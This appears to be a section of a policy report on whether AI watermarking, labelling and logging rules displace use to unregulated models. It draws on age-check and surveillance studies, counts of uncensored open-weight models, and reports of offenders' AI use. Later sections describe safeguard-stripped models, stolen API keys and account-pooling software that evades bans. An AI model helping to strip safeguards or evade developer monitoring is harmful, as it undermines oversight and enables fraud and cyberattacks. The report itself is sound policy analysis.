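Schilke and Reimann warn that the trust penalty for admitting AI use can "incentivize concealment". The strength of that incentive depends on the chance of exposure. If, to use invented numbers, a person loses one unit of trust by admitting AI use and two by being exposed, hiding it is the better choice when the chance of exposure is below 50%. A watermark that anyone can check might raise that chance to 80%. The expected loss from hiding would then be 1.6 units, so admitting AI use would be the better choice.

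If an unmarked tool brings the chance of exposure back down to 20%, the expected loss from hiding falls to 0.4, and switching is worthwhile for anyone who puts the trouble of doing so at less than the 0.6 units saved. A watermark can therefore encourage honesty if every good tool carries one, but push users toward unmarked tools if some good ones don't. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a theoretical study of online creators, also treats the decisions to use AI and to reveal or conceal it as responses to audiences and enforcement. According to the study, the best detectors often achieve less than 80% accuracy, so the risk of exposure may be modest without marks.

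There is plenty of evidence that people hide their AI use. Most of the 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) concealed it from classmates and instructors by closing tabs or dimming their screens. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of workplaces, cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than reports of other people's use.

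People who avoid disclosing AI use mostly want to protect their reputation. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) identifies fear of negative evaluation as a central factor in university students' intention to conceal AI use. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) worried that a simple label would make others think they had done no work, and they were more willing to explain exactly what the AI had contributed. Students interviewed for *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) often made cautious, partial disclosures instead of staying silent, and some feared that full disclosure would bring closer scrutiny of their work.

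Nearly all the concealment in these studies is easy, needs no new model and leaves the company's records intact. A student who dims a screen, for example, is still using the same chatbot. This weakens the inference that people who hide their AI use will move to unmarked tools, at least while hiding remains this easy.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four social media platforms, gives a rough idea of how much AI content goes unlabelled. It found a label or other visible disclosure on 58% of the AI-generated or 3D-rendered content in its sample, with a lower rate for content in risky contexts. The audit doesn't show why the other 42% had none. Some creators may have used tools that add no mark, but others may have removed the mark or chosen not to declare their use of AI, and the platforms do not reliably detect the marks that remain.

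### Would users leave over a watermark?

When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. The software developer Willison (2024) quotes this finding from a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents. In the same survey, 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. A separate worldwide survey found four-to-one support for an AI detection tool.

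This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring the link between marks and switching, but 30% is not an estimate of the displacement share. "Less" could mean anything from slightly less use to closing an account. Respondents probably had another large company in mind as the rival. The question also described a voluntary watermark at one company, whereas the EU's marking duty applies to OpenAI's competitors too. The figure matters most as a sign of commercial pressure. Willison thinks it helps explain why OpenAI had a working watermark for years without releasing it.

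In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would watermark its text worldwide to comply with the AI Act. Claude's word choices form a statistical pattern that software may later be able to detect, even after someone has copied or partly edited the text.

Within a week, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of the watermark, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Business Insider report. Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had subscribed to a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that text he had written himself would be marked even if Claude had only translated it or checked the spelling. He was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to xAI's Grok.

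His worry was well founded, since Anthropic confirms that the watermark shows only that Claude has processed a text, not who wrote it. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) raised a different objection, arguing that a writing tool should never sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed a hidden signal. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to avoid marked models even if everybody knows they use AI.

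This is evidence that a labelling duty can make people switch. It is stronger evidence than the reactions to Anthropic's identity checks, because the watermark was a response to a transparency rule. The effect appears to have been small. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations. The company has an interest in saying so, released no figures, and was speaking only days after the announcement. But Ramp's data for August, described above, also show no fall in the share of American businesses paying Anthropic. A few dozen cancellations would not show up in either source.

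It is also unclear whether people like Villarroya ended up outside the rules, since the marking duty covers Grok too. His move to Grok counts as displacement of ordinary use if Grok's text carries no mark, but otherwise he has switched companies and his text is still marked.

### How risky users might differ

None of these studies deliberately recruited people with harmful aims. The participants were students, office workers, people seeking emotional support and hobbyists, most of whom risked at most embarrassment from a label or a log. Someone planning a crime may fear prison, which is a much stronger reason to leave a service that keeps records. If so, ordinary users' tendency to stay with a service would understate how much risky use moves elsewhere.

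But the opposite is also possible. A scammer who writes to pensioners may not care about a watermark, because few victims will run a message through a detector. The watermark starts to matter when email providers or banks check for it automatically. Like ordinary users, a criminal can also enter false details or open a temporary chat, and so stay with the better model. Surveys cannot show which effect is larger, because few offenders would answer honestly.

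The difference between what users say they would do and what they actually do is easier to study, and Anthropic may already have the data. Models it launched from 2 August 2026 carried the watermark from the start, according to The News International's *Claude’s invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026), while the AI Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. If some older Claude models remained unmarked in between, customers who wanted to avoid the watermark could have switched to one of them. A jump in the use of those models after the announcement, especially on accounts Anthropic had already flagged for abuse, would be much stronger evidence of avoidance than any questionnaire.

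## Studies of comparable rules: age checks on websites and awareness of surveillance

No study has yet measured how much use AI transparency rules push toward unregulated models, but researchers have measured how people respond to laws that make adult websites check visitors' ages, and to news that a government is monitoring what they read and search for. The age-check laws are the closer parallel because some large websites obeyed them while their direct rivals did not.

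### Age checks in American states

Louisiana's age-check law took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 more states have since passed similar ones. These laws require websites with a substantial share of pornography, usually at least a third of their content, to verify that visitors are adults, for example from a government identity document. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly all of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and kept operating without checks.

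In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) studied what users did next. They used data from Comscore, a company that compensates volunteers, often with free software, for letting it record which websites they visit and for how long. The sample covered about 555,000 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. Comscore's software runs on the device itself, so unlike most other sources of traffic data, it can record a visit to Pornhub even if the visitor uses a VPN to appear to be in another state.

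The researchers compared devices in 15 states where Pornhub blocked access with devices in states where it had not yet done so, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after it. A national change in viewing habits would affect both groups and so cancel out. Time spent on Pornhub had followed similar trends in the two groups before the blocks.

Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPN use. About 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law, and 10 stopped.

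Of the 50 hours on restricted sites, 60% stayed there, 20% moved to unrestricted sites and 20% stopped. In the break-even model's terms, the displacement share was about 20%, and deterrence was about as large. After the laws, two-thirds of the remaining hours were on sites without checks, but most of these were not displaced, because people were already spending 50 hours there before the laws.

The VPN figure is probably too high because it includes all the time people still spent on sites with any restriction, and some of those sites admitted people who proved their age. Brown and colleagues consider such cases unimportant because Pornhub, which mostly offered no age check, accounted for "the vast majority" of time on restricted sites, but its share was 59% in their figures. More than half of the time they attribute to VPNs was on the other restricted sites. They also classified sites partly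 by visiting them in May 2026, so a few may have added restrictions only after the data end.

A cleaner estimate comes from Pornhub alone, where 46% of viewing time continued. This correction has little effect on the share of viewing displaced, because people who pass an age check or use a VPN have stayed with the restricted site.

Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers had data on more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful movement to them. People who left a blocked site seem to have picked the most familiar alternative. If ordinary AI users behaved the same way, they would be much more likely to move to a well-known service that ignores the rules than to a criminal forum.

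The study has important gaps. Comscore does not record private browsing, which many people use for pornography, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most viewing happens on phones. The results could differ for the most privacy-conscious viewers, whom a critic would worry about most. The panel also includes only adults, while the laws are meant to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing by less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But viewing fell further on computers in households with children than in those without, so the evidence on teenagers is mixed.

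### Why search data look different

The best-known earlier estimates come from Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*. They used Google Trends, which reports a search term's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100, and built a synthetic control for the states with laws from states without them. They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, and found similar results when they repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices of method.

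| | Change in searches over three months | Change in time spent, second month |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −54% |
| XVideos | +48.1% | +33% |
| VPNs | +23.6% | Not measured directly, but 46% of Pornhub time continued |
| Pornography in general | +4.3% (searches for "porn") | −8% |

The search figures are from Lang and colleagues, and the time figures are from Brown and colleagues. The 4.3% is from an earlier version of the search study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that people adapt "primarily by moving" to sites without checks. The time figures suggest instead that more viewing stayed on restricted sites than moved.

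The search figures for Pornhub and XVideos are percentages of different bases, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. Pornhub lost 0.76 minutes per device per week, while XVideos, which started smaller, gained 0.32. The 33% rise at XVideos therefore made up for only about two-fifths of what Pornhub lost.

Search data also capture new behavior better than habits. A regular visitor types a site's address or uses a bookmark, whereas someone who has just lost access has to search for an alternative. Similarly, a person may search for a VPN once and then use it for months. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, found that VPN searches jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and that the increase faded after about 20 weeks, while searches for "free porn" stayed about 25% higher. People may have given up on VPNs, or they may have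 stopped searching because they had already installed one.

VPNs also distort the data on where searches come from. Google usually infers a person's state from their internet address, so someone in Texas who connects through a server in California is counted as a Californian. Their searches disappear from the data for the state with the law and may appear in the data for a comparison state. Google Trends can still show that people reacted quickly and in which direction, but it is a poor basis for estimating the share of use that was displaced. A study that counted searches for "uncensored AI" after a labelling rule would have the same limitation.

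### British traffic after July 2025

The UK's Online Safety Act has required adult sites to carry out "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services had fallen by roughly a third by January 2026. This finding relies on estimates from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb.

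Ofcom also examined 58 services whose age-check status it knew. Traffic fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July and was broadly stable, on average, at those that never did. Of the 17 services without checks, traffic grew at 10, by between 8% and 365%. The largest percentage increases were at sites that started with very few visitors.

A Washington Post analysis gives a more dramatic impression. It looked at 90 of the largest adult sites and found that all 14 without age checks had gained British visitors, according to Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted*. This supports the claim that some people moved, but it doesn't show what share of the lost traffic those sites received. A list of currently popular sites also tends to include those that have recently grown. Ofcom's sample is less exposed to this problem, though it includes only 17 sites.

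The true fall in Britain may be much smaller than the recorded third, because Similarweb misses people who were already connected to a VPN when they began browsing. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million, although Ofcom cannot tell what they use them for. In the American data, total time on the top 25 sites fell by about 10%, but Comscore would have recorded a fall of between 24% and 41% if it had been unable to detect VPN visits, depending on how much of the continued viewing really used VPNs.

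The largest adult sites complied more widely in Britain than in the American states. The ten most popular in Britain now all check ages. heise online's *Mandatory age verification* reports that XVideos and Pornhub each lost 47% of their British traffic in the first two weeks of checks. BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports that Pornhub later put its loss at 77%. Because the obvious alternatives also checked ages, a British user who wanted to avoid a check had to find a less familiar site or use a VPN.

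Some British users have moved to sites without age checks. Since January 2026, the number of top 100 services with checks has declined steadily because sites without them have become more popular. This is the best evidence from either country that displacement can grow slowly after the initial shock, which the American study would have missed because it covered only eight weeks. Enforcement reduces the number of services that British users can reach without a check. Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of 88 services, and 73% of those services then added checks or blocked British users.

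Ofcom also has some data on the children the law is meant to protect. For *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), it used software to track the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. Within a month, 54 of them visited an adult site, and about half of those 54 visited only sites with checks. Five of the 54 had also visited adult sites during an earlier phase of the research, before the main duties applied. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using Pornhub alone to trying 25 sites, and spent nearly half his time on one with no check.

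Five children are too few to base an estimate on, but their behaviour fits the earlier point that a rule can stop casual users while determined ones keep looking. The determined users here are in the group the rule was written for.

### What people avoid when they feel watched

The closest evidence on the effects of a logging duty comes from research on surveillance, because logging does not block anyone. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from large internet companies.

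In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether the news of surveillance changed what people read on Wikipedia. He compared monthly views of articles on 48 terrorism-related topics, listed in Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, before and after June 2013. Views fell by almost 30%, and the longer-term trend changed too. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, adds that views fell more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. This pattern makes it more likely that fear of surveillance caused the fall, since there is no obvious reason why a general loss of interest in terrorism would be greater for those topics.

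Other events could still have distorted the result. Interest in terrorism depends on the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised readership just before the revelations, which would exaggerate the fall. English Wikipedia also has readers all over the world, so the totals do not isolate Americans. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) cautiously describes the drop as having "coincided with" the revelations.

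*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used a broader set of comparisons, following 282 search terms in 11 countries on Google Trends. People rated how sensitive each term was, including whether it might get someone into trouble with the government. Many of the terms came from a list that a US Department of Homeland Security agency used to monitor social media, and about 50 were more neutral, according to Priceonomics. In one version of the paper, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%.

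Americans did not cut back on searches for personally embarrassing terms, such as "escorts", though people in other countries did. If Americans had become more private about everything, those searches should have fallen too.

Press reports overstated this result. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) calls the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and the actual change "small but definite". The other countries are an imperfect comparison because the revelations were news there too. Google also does not fully explain how it produces its search data, as IZA World of Labor points out, so outsiders cannot rule out a change in the measurements.

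Both studies suggest that some people avoid sensitive topics when they think someone is watching. Hardly anyone who reads an encyclopedia article about terrorism is planning an attack, so nearly all of the reading lost in the fall of 10% to 30% was probably harmless, and some of it would have been useful to students, journalists and voters. The fall should therefore not be counted as the kind of deterrence that favours a rule. The studies also do not show that people stopped looking for the information. Someone who gave up searching on Google may have used another search engine or borrowed a book, which would be closer to displacement.

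If chatbot conversations are logged, someone worried about a relative's extremism or their own drug use might similarly decide not to ask about it. In a related calculation about age checks, Ford estimates that adults who use pornography outnumber minors who do by about 25 to 1. If losing access harms an adult as much as it benefits a minor, the law does more good than harm only if it deters minors at more than 25 times the rate at which it deters adults. If the benefit per minor is five times the harm per adult, the required ratio falls to five.

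The same trade-off applies to logging. Harmless users vastly outnumber offenders, but preventing one attack could outweigh deterring a great many harmless questions. Logging is therefore much easier to justify when it helps stop serious violence than when it catches petty cheating.

These studies suggest another way to test how users responded to the 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. OpenAI could check whether the share of conversations on sensitive subjects fell after the order, relative to the share on neutral subjects. Such a fall would show self-censorship even if nobody had closed an account.

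### How far the results carry over to AI

Most AI transparency rules require much less of users than an age check does. A notice that a chatbot is artificial takes a second to read, and a watermark, though some people dislike it, does not require a face scan or a passport. Users hardly notice disclosure duties, so the age-check results are almost no evidence of how users respond to them.

The difference matters because people seem to have been avoiding identification. In an Ofcom survey of people who use online pornography, 96% of those who chose not to prove their age had concerns about personal data. Of the checks completed on the services Ofcom analysed, 68% estimated age from a face, which does not require a name. One adult website quoted by Techdirt reported that only about 10% of visitors completed a check during a three-day test. The company opposes the rules and the test was short,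 but the figure suggests that people readily leave when a site asks who they are.

Pornhub's blocks were harsher still, because users in most states could not stay even if they were willing to prove their age. They had to use a VPN, go elsewhere or stop. Pornhub remained open in Louisiana, where the state's system told the site only that a visitor was over 18. Lang and colleagues still found that searches for Pornhub fell sharply there, much as in the states with blocks. An age check can therefore drive people away without a block, even when it is designed to protect privacy. Labels and logs are milder than Louisiana's check, but no study shows how mild a rule must be for people to stay.

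Displacement could also be larger for AI because a watermark is harder to avoid by appearing to be in another country. Age-check laws apply only in certain places, so a user can get around them with a VPN and stay on the same site. Some Italians used VPNs this way when their country blocked ChatGPT. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide, so a VPN does not remove it. Users who object must accept the mark, remove it, switch to another tool or stop. Most ordinary users would probably accept it, since it affects them little. People who need to pass off AI output as human would not accept it, and the age-check studies include no comparable group.

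The alternatives also differ in convenience. XVideos is free, looks much like Pornhub and opens in seconds, so it is close to a perfect substitute. A foreign chatbot that ignores labelling rules may be almost as easy to reach, but running a large open-weight model at home is harder. If only a fifth of restricted viewing moved to an alternative as convenient as XVideos, a label would probably move a smaller share of AI use to local models. This prediction is less certain for simple tasks that a small downloaded model can handle.

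These differences suggest that 20% is a high estimate for how much ordinary use a visible label or a routine log would displace. The share of risky use displaced could be higher, because offenders usually have more to lose than viewers of pornography do.

None of the studies measures harm. Brown and colleagues say they cannot tell whether less viewing left anyone better off, and they did not examine whether XVideos is more dangerous than Pornhub. They can show that people switched sites, but not that switching did more harm than the law prevented.

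The study's most relevant finding for AI may be that half of all viewing was already on sites that ignored the law, five times as much as the law displaced. If people who misuse AI behave similarly, most of the misuse that escapes a transparency rule would come from people who were using models the rule didn't cover before it existed.

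## Records of misuse: which models offenders use and how far modified weights have spread

Researchers can count the models that are available, but nobody can measure how often people misuse them on private computers. The most relevant models have been modified to remove their safeguards, so they answer many requests that a mainstream chatbot would refuse.

### How many modified models there are

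The most recent count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so can run on ordinary computers. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a modified model, and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

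An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, using data up to July 2025. That is more than three times the later study's count of 3,471, but most of the difference disappears when compressed copies are counted separately in both studies.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
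| What counts | Any text model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed |
| How they found models | Links between models and the data and models behind them | Keyword searches, then sorting by an AI model |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018, including 547 blends of several models |

The two definitions still differ too much for the table to show a trend. Lin and colleagues include models that needed no modification because their developers released them without safety training. One of these is the most downloaded model in their data, with nearly 20 million downloads.

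Lin and colleagues used a different search method because many people who upload a model say little about it. They mapped how 17,104 candidate models descended from other models and from particular datasets. They then trained a program on 2,436 models they already knew to be uncensored or not, and used it to classify the rest, partly by ancestry. They put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models the program had classed as uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for 22 open-weight models with their safeguards intact.

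10a Labs had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results, and the model rejected about 30% as irrelevant. No person checked a sample of its decisions, so the error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also counted repositories, the pages where people publish files, so the same weights can appear more than once. 10a Labs cites a third study, which counted 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests. Together, the studies are good evidence that thousands of these models are freely available, but the exact number depends on what one counts.

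The number of models is also a poor measure of how many people use them. The models in Lin and colleagues' data had about 179 million downloads in total (the average per model multiplied by the number of models), and ten models account for 47% of those downloads. About 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Some downloads will have come from automated systems or people who tried a model once.

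The figure for malicious applications is the least certain. 10a Labs classed 411 applications as malicious because they seemed designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals examine 229 similar applications. The professionals classed only 14 (6%) as built for malicious services and thought most of the rest had benign purposes. All 14 were for explicit or offensive role-play or storytelling, such as one that imitated Hitler. The samples come from different dates, but the wide gap between the results is probably largely due to how each team defined "malicious". For example, a tool that looks for weaknesses in a network could be used by a criminal or by a company testing its own defences.

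Few of the applications seem to have attracted much interest. GitHub users, who can "star" projects they like, had given the 1,643 applications in the 10a Labs data about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each.

### Why copies outlast the original

When Hugging Face removes a modified model, other people have often already copied it. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original, usually published by someone else. Only 24% of the people and groups who produce modified models also redistribute them. The copies are spread across different accounts, file formats and websites, so each removal affects only one copy. People who have already downloaded the file still have it after the online copies are removed.

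Lin and colleagues also searched five other hosting platforms for the 11,598 models in their study and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Some of these platforms copy material from Hugging Face to enlarge their own collections, so a modified model can spread without any effort from its maker.

One large redistributor's profile, with 936 compressed copies of models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says other copies of those models remain available elsewhere. But it did not follow a sample of removed models to see how many survived or how much harder they became to find, and a removal could still deter someone who gives up after one search.

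Supply is also concentrated. Three redistributors published 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the producers had published only one modified model each. Action against a few redistributors would therefore affect far more files than action against the same number of producers, but others could take their place, especially since much of the work is automated.

### Growth compared with the dates of the rules

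Most of the growth in the supply of modified models came before transparency rules applied, which suggests that the rules did not drive it. In Lin and colleagues' data, the number of new models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The EU's first disclosure duties applied from August 2025 and California's SB 53 from January 2026.

10a Labs found a second increase, from about 89 original modified models published a month in the 22 months before November 2025 to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The company attributes the increase mainly to a free tool that appeared in November 2025 and let people without specialist knowledge modify models. None of the transparency rules described above took effect that month.

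The tool accounts for a little over half of the new models. Other methods account for roughly 150 a month, still well above 89. Some of those may come from people who used the tool without mentioning it, since a fifth of the originals have no information on how they were made. The remaining growth could also have other causes, such as a better selection of open-weight models to start from. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs thinks reflects what was available rather than a preference for Chinese models.

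Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the new tool existed. 10a Labs links this acceleration to a distribution service that lets developers install a model with one command. This suggests that ease of use matters more than the number of models available.

The EU's disclosure duties are a poor explanation, even though they started at about the same time, because users would hardly have noticed them and the largest developers mostly ignored them for the first year. The labelling duties cannot have contributed, because they began five months after the data end. A count that continued past August 2026 would be more informative, especially for image and voice models, whose users have more reason to avoid having their output marked.

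### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Whether an offender does more damage after moving to an outside model depends partly on how capable that model is. Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight ones do now. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes estimates of the lag in both general ability and cybersecurity. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have made their own estimates.

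| What they measured | Best open-weight performance | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 | 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026 | 4 months |
| Longer simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, similar to Opus 4.5 from November 2025 | 7 months |
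| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and its October figure for cyber ability is at the upper end of AISI's range. These differences are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them.

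Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so secret questions are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

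When closed models improve quickly, open-weight models can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November.

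The lag matters little for tasks that models have long done well. Fraudsters do not need a frontier model to write a convincing email in good Italian, so those who move to an outside model probably get emails that are just as good. However, the developer can no longer spot the abuse. In the break-even model, hu is then higher than h1, and it also exceeds h0 if the old service's voluntary monitoring was catching some fraudsters before the rule.

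For the most difficult attacks, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time. If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, companies have a few months to repair it before an open-weight model can find it too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap leaves less time for repairs. Models behind the frontier can still be useful to attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

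These figures describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive hardware or a rented server. An offender with a laptop has to use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. About 41% of the modified models that 10a Labs counted are sized for laptops and home computers, so many offenders who switch to a modified model lose more capability than the lag for the best open-weight models implies.

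Some offenders may not need a modified model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on the American models CAISI tested for comparison. A count of modified models therefore leaves out some models that a hacker could use.

### What offenders used in early 2026

Despite this choice, offenders in the first half of 2026 seem to have preferred mainstream services. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, reports that people of all skill levels on criminal forums were interested in running models themselves, but most were disappointed with the results. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and complained that local models made things up. One seller of hacking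 tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive".

Similar evidence comes from an open-source security tool that Check Point Research examined. Its makers compared models for writing code that exploits software flaws. Leading commercial models reliably produced code that would compile, at about three cents per flaw, while the makers described local models' output as "often broken". The comparison included GPT-4, now an old model, and today's open-weight models would presumably do better.

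The most advanced case in the digest also involved a commercial product. One developer used the paid version of an AI coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to write 88,000 lines of malware in under a week. Check Point Research at first thought a team had written it, and learned how it was made only because the developer had left internal files exposed. As far as the digest shows, the service's own monitoring played no part in the discovery, so using a commercial tool does not guarantee effective monitoring.

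State-backed hackers could presumably afford to run large models privately, yet many use American services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini models to research targets, write deceptive messages and fix code. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week throughout its operations. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules, and Google disabled the accounts it found.

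This counts against the assumption that the most capable offenders leave first. These groups had good reason to expect that Google kept records, but they kept using Gemini, perhaps because it was convenient or because each request looked harmless on its own. Google cannot see the groups that left, so its report shows that some capable offenders tolerate monitoring, but not how many.

In July, a threat analyst at the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models required technical expertise and computing power (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). Other researchers interviewed for the article thought these barriers were falling.

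### Resold access to mainstream models

Some products that look like unregulated models are mainstream models under another name. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that an underground toolkit advertised as a custom, private, self-hosted AI for writing malware actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google attributes this to criminals' difficulty building their own models.

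Forum sellers also offer shared accounts and API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos. An API key is a code that lets software send requests to a model through the owner's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that thieves often steal these keys from people who run poorly secured AI software, so the victim pays for the offender's requests.

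By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen this become more organized. Criminals and state-backed groups were using software that registers accounts automatically, exploits free trials and combines many accounts into one. If a company closes an account, the software switches to another. Offenders would have little reason to go to this effort if they considered open-weight models just as good.

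Reselling access to a model weakens logging and identity checks much more than it weakens labelling. The developer's records may list the victim of a stolen key instead of the offender, and pooled accounts mix the requests of many people. But if the developer marks its model's output, the mark remains unless the reseller removes it. Part of the "underground" use that critics fear also still passes through a covered developer's computers, where the developer can refuse a request or notice a pattern of abuse.

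The AI products sold on forums may not work as advertised. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and Sophos did not test most of the products it describes. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more advertisements from criminals looking for specialists to operate AI for them, which suggests that many offenders lack the skill to use even a mainstream model well for crime, let alone run their own.

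### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a somewhat different picture in November, reporting more AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software, designed for companies to test their own security, that directs AI agents to search for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

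This is the best evidence so far that attackers use open-weight models in real operations and not just in forum experiments. It is recent and draws on reports from victims, who may notice an attack whichever model the attacker used. But the agency did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, which mostly means access to mainstream services. Its account is therefore consistent with either a large or a small move to outside models.

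The NCSC attributes the rise to the price of open models and the spread of attack software, which are much better explanations than the EU's labelling duties. Those duties began a month before the rise, but a connection is unlikely because the marking duty does not cover source code.

According to Martin, the NCSC found that the AI tools gave attackers no capability that a typical offender would otherwise lack, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI did make the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. For attacks like these, a model's price matters more than a six-month lag in ability, because an attacker looking for every way into a thousand companies has to run the model many times. Outside models could therefore be as harmful as the best closed models, or more harmful if attackers can afford many more attempts with them.

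### Sexual content and images of real people

Open-weight models are widely used to produce sexual text. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on models without proper safeguards. Of these, 37 offered explicit, often erotic role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold subscriptions from $19.99 a month. It had renamed two open-weight models so that customers would not recognise them. Some users had created role-plays that involved child sexual abuse, and the service had begun to remove these role-plays.

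Even these services often use more than one type of model. About 71% of the 52 applications also offered closed models or open-weight models with safeguards, and the role-play service kept OpenAI's GPT-4 for customers on its more expensive plans. An operator can send ordinary conversation to a closed model and anything that model would refuse to a modified one, so the closed model's developer sees only the ordinary conversation.

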